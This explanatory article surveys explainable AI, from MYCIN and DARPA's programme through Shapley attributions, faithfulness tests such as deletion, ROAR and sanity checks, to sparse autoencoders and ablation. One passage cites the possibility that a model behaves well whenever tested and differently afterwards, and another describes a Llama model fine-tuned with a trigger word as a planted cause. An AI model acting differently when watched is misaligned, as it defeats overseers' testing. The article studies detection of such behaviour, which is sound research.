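# Explainability and its effect on the safety and reliability of AI

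## What is an explanation of an AI system, and how could it make the system safer?

An explanation of an AI system is information given to a person about why the system produced an output or how it works. Explainability is the degree to which people can get such information about a particular system, and it varies widely. Engineers once wrote the rules of most AI programs by hand and could read them. Most modern systems instead learn from data. A training procedure adjusts a set of numbers, from a handful to many billions, until the system's outputs fit the examples. In larger systems, nobody can simply read the resulting rule from these numbers, and researchers call such a system a black box. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, look for ways to explain these systems.

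According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), the word "explanation" has no settled meaning in the field, and what it refers to there has none of the properties that philosophers of science traditionally expect of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, usefully divides explaining into two stages: a method produces facts about the model, then a person interprets them. Either stage can fail on its own. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Many explanations have only one of these properties.

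### From expert systems to DARPA

The idea of explainable AI is nearly as old as AI itself. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces it to 1958, when John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed systems that would be transparent by design. Working explanation features arrived in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules collected from human specialists. The best-known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. When MYCIN asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful because they displayed the same rules the program ran, but doctors did not necessarily find a chain of rules enlightening.

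Neural networks have no such rules to print. *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the abbreviation XAI to 2004, when van Lent and colleagues used it for software that explained the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in simulation games. The term became popular through DARPA, the US military's research agency, which planned a programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as helping end users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2017), lists questions a user should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

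*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that many high-scoring AI agents were too brittle to explain at all. It also reports that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and were hard to talk out of them.

### Six ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to those who score 60 or above. An applicant scores 48. What could the bank tell her?

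It could give her a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The average applicant scores 65. Her existing debts contribute −12 points, her short credit history −8 and her income +3, which add up to −17, the gap between her score and the average. For an image, an attribution gives each pixel a share, which researchers draw as a heatmap, or saliency map. Clearing her debts would not necessarily add 12 points, though people easily misread an attribution as advice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most of these methods compute associations relative to a reference point, not the effect of changing something in the world.

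An applicant who was refused a loan and wants to know what would have got her the loan needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. For example, if her debts had been $4,000 lower, she would have scored 60 and got the loan. A refusal usually has many counterfactuals (a longer credit history might also have been enough), and a person or a program chooses which one she sees.

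A loan officer might prefer an explanation based on similar cases. For example, the bank's software could show the five past borrowers whose records most resemble the applicant's, four of whom fell behind on repayments. This is concrete and easy to understand, but the model may never have compared borrowers with each other. Which borrowers appear also depends on how the software measures similarity.

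Attributions, counterfactuals and similar explanations are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. A bank could avoid needing one by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard with fixed points for each answer. The model's calculation is then the explanation, and an applicant can check it herself. Wiggerthale and Reich (2024) warn in *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, a review of high-stakes uses, that simpler models often predict less accurately. A bank can also train a small tree to imitate its large model. The applicant can read that tree, but it is still a post hoc explanation because the large model made the decision.

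Researchers with access to the model's internals can try to explain how it works through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal representations and calculations that produce a neural network's behaviour. In the bank's network, they might find a group of units that respond to the applicant's neighbourhood, switch the group off (an ablation), and see the score rise from 48 to 63. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the study of what neural networks can compute and learn back to work from 1969 and the 1980s. They begin their account of modern work with a 2014 study which found that the early layers of image networks detect edges. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting candidate concepts from language models with billions of parameters.

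If a language model handles the application, the applicant can ask it why she was refused. The reply will be fluent and specific, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process forces it to match the calculation behind the refusal. The same doubt applies to a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Language models can easily produce plausible reasons, even for wrong answers. For the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers took a right and a wrong answer to each of twelve factual questions and asked ChatGPT to explain why each was correct. It produced usable explanations for all twenty-four answers.

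### Where the numbers in an attribution come from

The most thoroughly studied recipe for feature attribution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Applied to a model, it works like this. Put the inputs in a random order and switch them on one at a time. Note how much the output changes when input $i$ comes on. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders. In symbols:

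$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are on. The bracket is the change in output when input $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

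Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what counts as turning an input off. The simplest choice is to replace the input with its value in a baseline, a reference case used for comparison.

Take a model that outputs 1 only if both of two inputs are 1, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. A bank's version might approve a loan only if the applicant has a steady income ($x_1 = 1$) and a clean record ($x_2 = 1$). To explain an approval, the output at $(1,1)$, against the baseline $(0,0)$, start with the output for each possible group:

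$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = f(1,0) = 0, \quad v(\{2\}) = f(0,1) = 0, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

There are only two orders. If input 1 comes on first, the output stays at 0. If it comes on after input 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. So

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and by the same reasoning $\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The halves add up to 1, the whole difference between the approved applicant and the baseline.

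Shapley proved that only this formula has all of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for a combination of two games are the same combination of their separate shares. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal, but it guarantees less than it seems to, because the proof starts from $v$, and $v$ depends on what "off" means. If we compare the same approved applicant with somebody who already has the steady income, the baseline becomes $(1,0)$. Switching on input 1 then changes nothing in either order, and switching on input 2 always raises the output from 0 to 1, so the shares become 0 and 1. The model and the decision are the same, but all the credit now goes to the clean record. Sarpong and Commey, who work through a version of this example, regard both sets of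 shares as valid because they answer different questions.

The baseline can be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. A rejected applicant can get a diploma but can't change her age, so *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests using a baseline with her own age. Age then receives no share, and the explanation covers only what she could change. The same baseline would be unsuitable for an auditor looking for age discrimination, because it sets age's share to zero however the model uses age.

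Other definitions of "off" have other problems. One popular definition averages the output over the people in the data who match the applicant on the inputs that are on. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it on a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten available inputs, and it gave non-zero shares to the seven the model ignored. Shares like these could lead an auditor to accuse a bank of using an input that its model ignores. Calculating the shares exactly also requires the output for every group of inputs. With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ groups, so beyond about 20 inputs software generally has to estimate the shares.

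### Safety, reliability and trust

A post hoc explanation does not change the system's output, so an applicant who scored 48 still has a score of 48 after reading it. The explanation can make the system safer only if someone acts on it.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an international standard's definition of reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a set period under set conditions. Safety means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop had no single definition of safety, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sorts theirs into safety concerning the states a system may enter, safety against attackers, and safety for the people who deal with it. A system can be reliable but unsafe if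 its designers require it to do something harmful.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, so it can rise even when the system hasn't changed. The experiment above with ChatGPT explanations shows this, because the researchers fixed the answers in advance. They gave each of 308 US adults eight hard factual questions and showed them an AI assistant's answers with or without explanations. When there were no links to sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Confidence also rose in both cases.

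Those figures imply that explanations would still raise the average score of people using any assistant that is right more than about three times in ten. But they would do so by getting people to agree with the assistant more often, which would make its wrong answers harder to catch. The average score is therefore the wrong measure where one bad output can kill someone.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made the 179 participants more confident that the language model was right, but no better at telling when it was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure". The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all far behind current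 ones, though the result is as much about readers as about models. Even a "placebic" explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content, can have an effect. An example is "the system refused you on the basis of its assessment". In one experiment reviewed in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), placebic explanations strongly raised people's agreement with an AI classifier, compared with no explanation. In another, they raised trust only when readers thought the explanation came from a human.

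Explanations do not always increase trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested ordinary classifiers and found that explanations never raised the trust people reported. They lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. They had no effect on trust in one that was right 3% of the time, which people distrusted whatever explanation it came with, though a classifier that inaccurate is easy to spot. DARPA's managers had recognized the difficulty. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write of systems that users can "appropriately" trust, where the key word is "appropriately". Wiggerthale and Reich still found in 2024 that many applications of explainable AI aimed more at transparency and usability than at safety.

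### Four routes from explanation to safety

In the usual theory, explanations produce understanding, which then serves a further goal such as safety or easier debugging. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) takes this theory from earlier models of explainability. The goal determines whose understanding matters. A loan officer can reject a bad output, a developer can fix a fault, an investigator can find unsafe behaviour before it does harm, and a loan applicant can contest a decision. Each route from explanation to goal needs the same four links, but what a link requires depends on the person.

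| Route | The explanation is faithful | The person understands it | The person can act on it | The action improves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user rejects a bad output | It shows what the model relied on in this case | The loan officer notices that the reason is a bad one | The officer has the time and authority to override the score | Overrides fall on wrong outputs more often than on right ones |
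| A developer repairs a fault | It points to the true cause, across many cases | The developer can tell a fault from a harmless oddity | The developer can change the data or the model | The repair removes the fault and adds no worse one |
| An investigator finds unsafe behaviour | It holds even where the model behaves well under test | The investigator recognises the pattern as dangerous | Somebody can restrict or halt the system | The restriction prevents harm, and false alarms are rare |
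| An affected person contests a decision | It gives the real grounds of the decision | A layperson can follow it | There is an appeal, and the person knows of it | The reviewer reverses wrong decisions |

A chain like this is less reliable than its individual links. If each of the four links held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about two times in five. Guidance tends to concentrate on the early links. NIST (2021) set out four principles for explainable systems: the system provides explanations, individual users can understand them, they correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system operates only within the limits it was designed for. These principles cover understanding and faithfulness, but not whether anyone is in a position to act on the explanation.

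An explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its answer can sometimes still help a user, if it contains a visible mistake. Of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote on request for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Participants did better on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This protection is fragile, because a model could write more consistent explanations without becoming any more accurate.

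A false explanation of a failure leads a developer to repair the wrong part of the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes what a complete formal safety argument based on explaining and repairing failures would include. The developer records the failures, tests competing hypotheses about their cause with ablations, audits and counterfactuals, and shows that a repair removes the hazard and is in use. The argument depends as much on checking the repair as on the explanation.

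Investigators need the most faithful explanations, because they want to know about behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal. Barez and colleagues argue that a model could behave well whenever people test it and differently afterwards, and that tests of behaviour alone may miss this. They give this as a main reason for studying a model's internals, but say nobody yet knows whether current methods are good enough to detect it.

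For the refused loan applicant, the problem is more likely to be a lack of power to act on the explanation. NIST's modest claim that transparency is often necessary for redress is probably right. Even if she has a faithful explanation and understands it perfectly, her loan is still refused if the bank offers no appeal, or if the person hearing the appeal only rereads the score. Some laws now require organisations to explain such decisions, but an organisation does not have to reconsider a decision just because it has explained it.

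## How do researchers test whether an explanation of a prediction is true to the model?

Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that it rejected her because of her debts, when its model marked her down for her neighbourhood. She will appeal on the wrong grounds and have no way to know it. Debts are a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so the false explanation is probably more plausible than the true one. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore tests only its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model.

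Faithfulness is hard to test because there is usually no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if researchers knew which inputs mattered to a model, they would not need to estimate this. Researchers have developed several indirect tests, mostly for feature attributions, but *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers, found that people apply explanations widely without validating their reliability well enough.

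The tests mostly compare the same few attribution methods. The simplest is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. Gradient × input multiplies that slope by the input's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. LIME makes many variations of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

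### Deleting the important inputs

In the deletion test, researchers take a photograph that a model labels "husky" and rank its pixels by how much the explanation credits each one for that label. They replace the top few per cent with grey, run the model again, and repeat with the next few per cent until the whole picture is grey. If the ranking is faithful, the score for "husky" should fall sharply early in the process. The insertion test starts from a grey picture and restores the most important pixels first. For text, researchers measure how far the output falls without the top-ranked words ("comprehensiveness") and how far it falls with only those words left ("sufficiency").

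Deletion tests show when an attribution credits pixels the model ignores, because greying out those pixels hardly changes the output. But the output can also fall because a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and a model may respond to it unpredictably. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs at random, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the first network's accuracy must have fallen largely because the altered photographs were unlike its training data.

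The result of the deletion test also depends on the choice of grey as the replacement. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods with 11 different replacements, including black, average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing the replacement that suits it. They also proved that this happens even for linear models. For example, if $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(1, 5)$, replacing the first input with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing the second lowers it by 5. Gradient × input gives 3 and 5, so it ranks the inputs correctly. If random noise is added to an input instead, the output changes by three times the noise for the first input and by the noise itself for the second. The correct ranking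 is then the one given by the plain gradient, which is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second.

Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score builds up while the picture is still far from anything in the training data. Most of the deletion score comes from the early steps, when the picture still looks fairly normal. The collapse that Hooker and colleagues saw at 90% removal is therefore a bigger problem for insertion, while deletion's main weakness is what replaces the removed pixels.

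It is hard to find a neutral replacement for the removed parts of an image. Networks confidently classified images containing only the replacement, so a patch that looks empty to a person can still affect a model's prediction. Filling the gaps with a generative model can restore the evidence that was removed. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the missing snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead computed, for each network, an image that produces zeros in its second-to-last layer. This removed more information than the usual replacements and stayed closer to the training data, but each model needs its own image.

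### Removing them and retraining

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar pictures by training new networks on them. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), first computes an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets. The researcher then replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each picture with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The researcher repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks for each percentage. Because the new networks were trained on pictures with grey patches, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information.

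Across three image datasets, the popular methods of gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than choosing pixels at random, and mostly did worse. The same methods had appeared to work when tested without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which take the average square and the variance of 15 noisy maps respectively, did far better than random.

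Retraining exposed a bad ranking in an experiment on artificial data where only 4 of 16 inputs carried any information. The researchers ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top, and removed them from the top down. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the useful ones were left to remove.

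Retraining, though, produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the husky classifier relies entirely on snow, and a faithful saliency map marks the snow. If researchers remove the snow and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the dog. Accuracy then barely falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can make a good ranking of inputs look poor in this way. They recommend testing at several levels of removal, in the hope that accuracy will drop sharply once the last redundant input is gone.

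ROAR also favours block-like maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle, neither of which depends on a model. On photographs of birds, with half the area removed, retrained accuracy was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle, which makes the rectangle a much better explanation by ROAR's standard. Blurring a real saliency map also makes it more block-like, but cannot add information about the model because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to remove such distortions. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so shape may explain part of that win.

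### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests that change the model and keep the images the same. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are randomised. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map for a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

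Gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided Backprop failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects in a picture without using a model. Such maps can still look convincing because people would expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline. With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative credit had lost all relation to the original almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird stays visible regardless of what the model computes.

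Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. Plain gradients passed the test but did no better than random importance scores under ROAR.

Failing a sanity check is also less conclusive than it first appeared, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop passed on these pictures, marking whichever object determined the label. How the weights are randomised can also affect the measurements, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). I would still not use a method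 that fails on the kind of data I was working with.

### Planting a known cause

The most direct test is to build a model whose reasons are already known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each performs one simple task. One network adds up its inputs with fixed weights, and another computes a logical AND. A third imitates a medical case in which one input cancels the effect of another. A normal temperature usually suggests lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The researchers ran common attribution methods on 1,000 test examples per network, repeated this five times, and measured the average squared error against the correct attribution.

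They also fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so that they knew what caused the response. They then measured what share of the credit each method gave to that word. The table shows each method's error on the hand-built networks, where 0 is perfect, and the trigger word's share of the credit, where 1 is perfect. The shares are from the version of the model that responded most reliably.

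| Method | Weighted sum (error) | AND (error) | Cancelling inputs (error) | Trigger word (share of credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.175 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.040 |
| LIME (linear version on the networks) | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.179 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.470 | 0.135 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.669 |
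| Feature ablation | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.000 |

Every method handles a weighted sum, but none is good at everything. Integrated Gradients was perfect on AND and nearly useless on the trigger word. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the method follows a straight line between baseline and input, and there is nothing halfway between two words. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, yet their errors on AND were 0.355 and 0.010. A gap that large probably comes from the estimation, so anyone who reports "the SHAP values" should also report how they calculated them. Feature ablation, which removes one piece of the input at a time, was perfect when a single word was the whole cause.

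The benchmark also revealed a bug in a popular software library's version of another method, DeepLIFT. That version had an average error of 62.9 on a network in which some inputs have no effect on the predicted class. The error fell to zero when the calculation was done as the method's inventors intended. Without a known answer to check against, a user could easily have mistaken the bug's effect for a fact about the model.

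Planted causes provide a less decisive test when the model has to learn them. In the version of the Llama model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method gave the trigger word more than 8% of the credit. The methods may have failed, or the trigger may have had less influence on the output. The image results are more encouraging. When shapes and backgrounds varied independently in the training pictures, attributions for a convolutional network gave the shape over 90% of the credit. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the shape got only about half the credit, as expected if the network had learned to use the background. These results don't show whether developers can use attribution maps to find faults they don't already know about.

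A hand-built network is also much simpler than a real model, and deciding which attributions are correct still involves a choice. Lee and colleagues worked out their correct attributions by switching inputs to a baseline, usually zero. Hardly anyone would dispute the result for the trigger word, but for an AND, a different rule for dividing the credit would give different attributions.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) compares methods on real datasets instead. It turns each method's explanations back into a predictor and measures how closely that predictor matches the original model on new cases. SHAP came first and LIME last. Between them were partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, which chart how the output changes on average with one input. SHAP led these two by 0.096 and 0.085 on $R^2$, a scale where 1 is a perfect match.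 The result is useful for choosing a method to summarise a model, but a predictor can match the model on most cases and still be badly wrong about a particular case.

### The disagreement problem

People often run several explanation methods and check whether the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

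The researchers turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods on four datasets covering criminal risk scores, credit, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank. For photographs, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001). LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on photographs (0.90) when both scored large patches instead of pixels, so agreement depends strongly on the size of the unit being scored.

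Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the criminal risk data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Picard and colleagues' proof for the linear case groups the methods in the same way. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to an input, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients measure how much the input's actual value contributed. For example, a loan model can be very sensitive to missed payments, even though they contribute nothing to the score of an applicant who has none. I think many reported disagreements are of this kind, although the KernelSHAP results show that estimation error also contributes.

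Few practitioners resolve disagreements this way. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to decide. Participants who did choose tended to pick KernelSHAP.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. If developers can train a model so that the methods agree, that agreement can't by itself show that the methods are right.

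### Impossibility theorems and narrower questions

Better estimation would not solve everything, because even a perfectly calculated attribution leaves some questions open. Take the model from the Shapley calculation, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and compare it with one that outputs their average:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2 \qquad\qquad g(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$$

At $(1,1)$, against the baseline $(0,0)$, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients attribute one half to each input in both models. Changing the first input to 0 reduces the output of $f$ to 0, but reduces the output of $g$ only to one half. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell whether losing one input would eliminate the output or halve it. Checking that the attributions add up to the total does not help, since they do in both models. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to add up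 pass this check trivially.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, proved a much more general result. Take a yes-or-no question about how a model behaves near some input, such as whether the score would rise if the applicant earned a little more. Someone sees only the attribution and has to answer. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when yes is right, specificity is the chance of answering no when no is right, and each is taken for the least favourable model. Under the theorem's assumptions,

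$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the method has two of the properties in Shapley's proof: the shares add up to the total (completeness), and the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions (linearity). Integrated Gradients also has both. The theorem further assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

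A model whose only input is income shows why this causes problems. An applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is $30,000. The model outputs 10 at $50,000 and 7 at $30,000, so completeness requires an attribution of +3. Because the attribution depends only on these two end points, it is the same whether the output is still rising at $50,000 or peaked at $45,000 and is falling. By linearity, the same problem arises in models that add up many such parts.

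This worst case does not show that attributions mislead about every model. If the model is known to be linear, the slope can be worked out from the +3, but people mostly want attributions for models they don't know to be linear. Simple models can be affected too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proposes giving credit to groups of inputs as well as to single ones. In the example above, all the credit for $f$ would go to the pair, since neither input has any effect alone, while the credit for $g$ would be split equally between the two inputs, with nothing extra for the pair. The two models would then have different explanations. However, most models have far too many possible groups to list, so a method has to select a few.

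The best response to the theorems is to ask a narrower question. Bilodeau and colleagues find that, for a precisely stated task, running the model many times can work better than more complex attribution methods. If the question is about a very small change, the plain gradient is often enough. To learn what happens when only the first input changes to 0, researchers can run the model with that input at 0, which lowers the output by 1 for $f$ and by one half for $g$. For $f$, doing this to each input in turn gives two effects of 1. These effects answer the question, but they are not shares of the output, because they add up to 2 and the output is only 1.

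Attributions are still useful when the baseline is stated. For example, a bank that compares an applicant with its average approved applicant can correctly report how the Shapley rule divides the difference between their scores among her debts, income and credit history. If she wants to know whether paying off $4,000 of debt would get her the loan, the bank should run the model again with her debt reduced by that amount.

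## How are explanations of a model's internal workings tested?

Rerunning a bank's model with an applicant's debt lowered by $4,000 shows how the score changes, but not how the model calculates it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe that calculation. They can test a description by changing numbers inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. Most of this work is now on language models.

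### Features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Every layer reads these lists and adds something to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons called MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Activations are the values inside the network for a given input.

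A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predicts the concept and that changing the feature changes behaviour connected with the concept. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce some behaviour. For example, if a model completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32, a proposed circuit might consist of attention heads that carry the 32 to the end of the sentence and neurons that then raise the scores of larger numbers.

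Features are hard to find because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example from an image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

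### How a sparse autoencoder produces candidate features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. Researchers record the activations $h$ at one place in the model over a large body of text. The autoencoder turns each $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, often 2 to 16 times as long as $h$, and then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Calling the rebuilt version $\hat{h}$, the standard training objective is to minimise

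$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the activations are $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The strengths add up to 7 the first way and 5 the second, so the penalty is lower when the autoencoder uses the third direction. If the model uses the first two directions separately, the autoencoder has wrongly merged two features into one.

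The features an autoencoder finds are only candidate explanations. People or language models name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the name can be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would miss such cases. In poorly tuned autoencoders, 10–50% of the features in the dictionary almost never activate.

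### Ablating, isolating and swapping

A feature that becomes active on French text could be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, researchers intervene.

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers switch off the proposed year-comparing circuit and see whether the model gets worse at choosing numbers above 32. They can replace the circuit's activations with zero, with their average over many texts, or with those from an altered sentence, such as one where the war starts in 1701 and nearly any end year is possible. The choice affects the result, as it does with greyed-out pixels. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison. They recommend measuring the damage to other tasks too, because a component that the model needs for every sentence would otherwise look like part of a circuit for comparing years. Their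 specificity score is the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on all the tasks tested. If ablation lowers performance by 3 points on the year task and by 0.25 on each of four other tasks, specificity is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Equal damage to all five would give 20%.

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, researchers do the reverse: they leave the circuit running and replace everything outside it. The usual measure is the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers:

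$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{fully ablated}}{\text{full model} - \text{fully ablated}}$$

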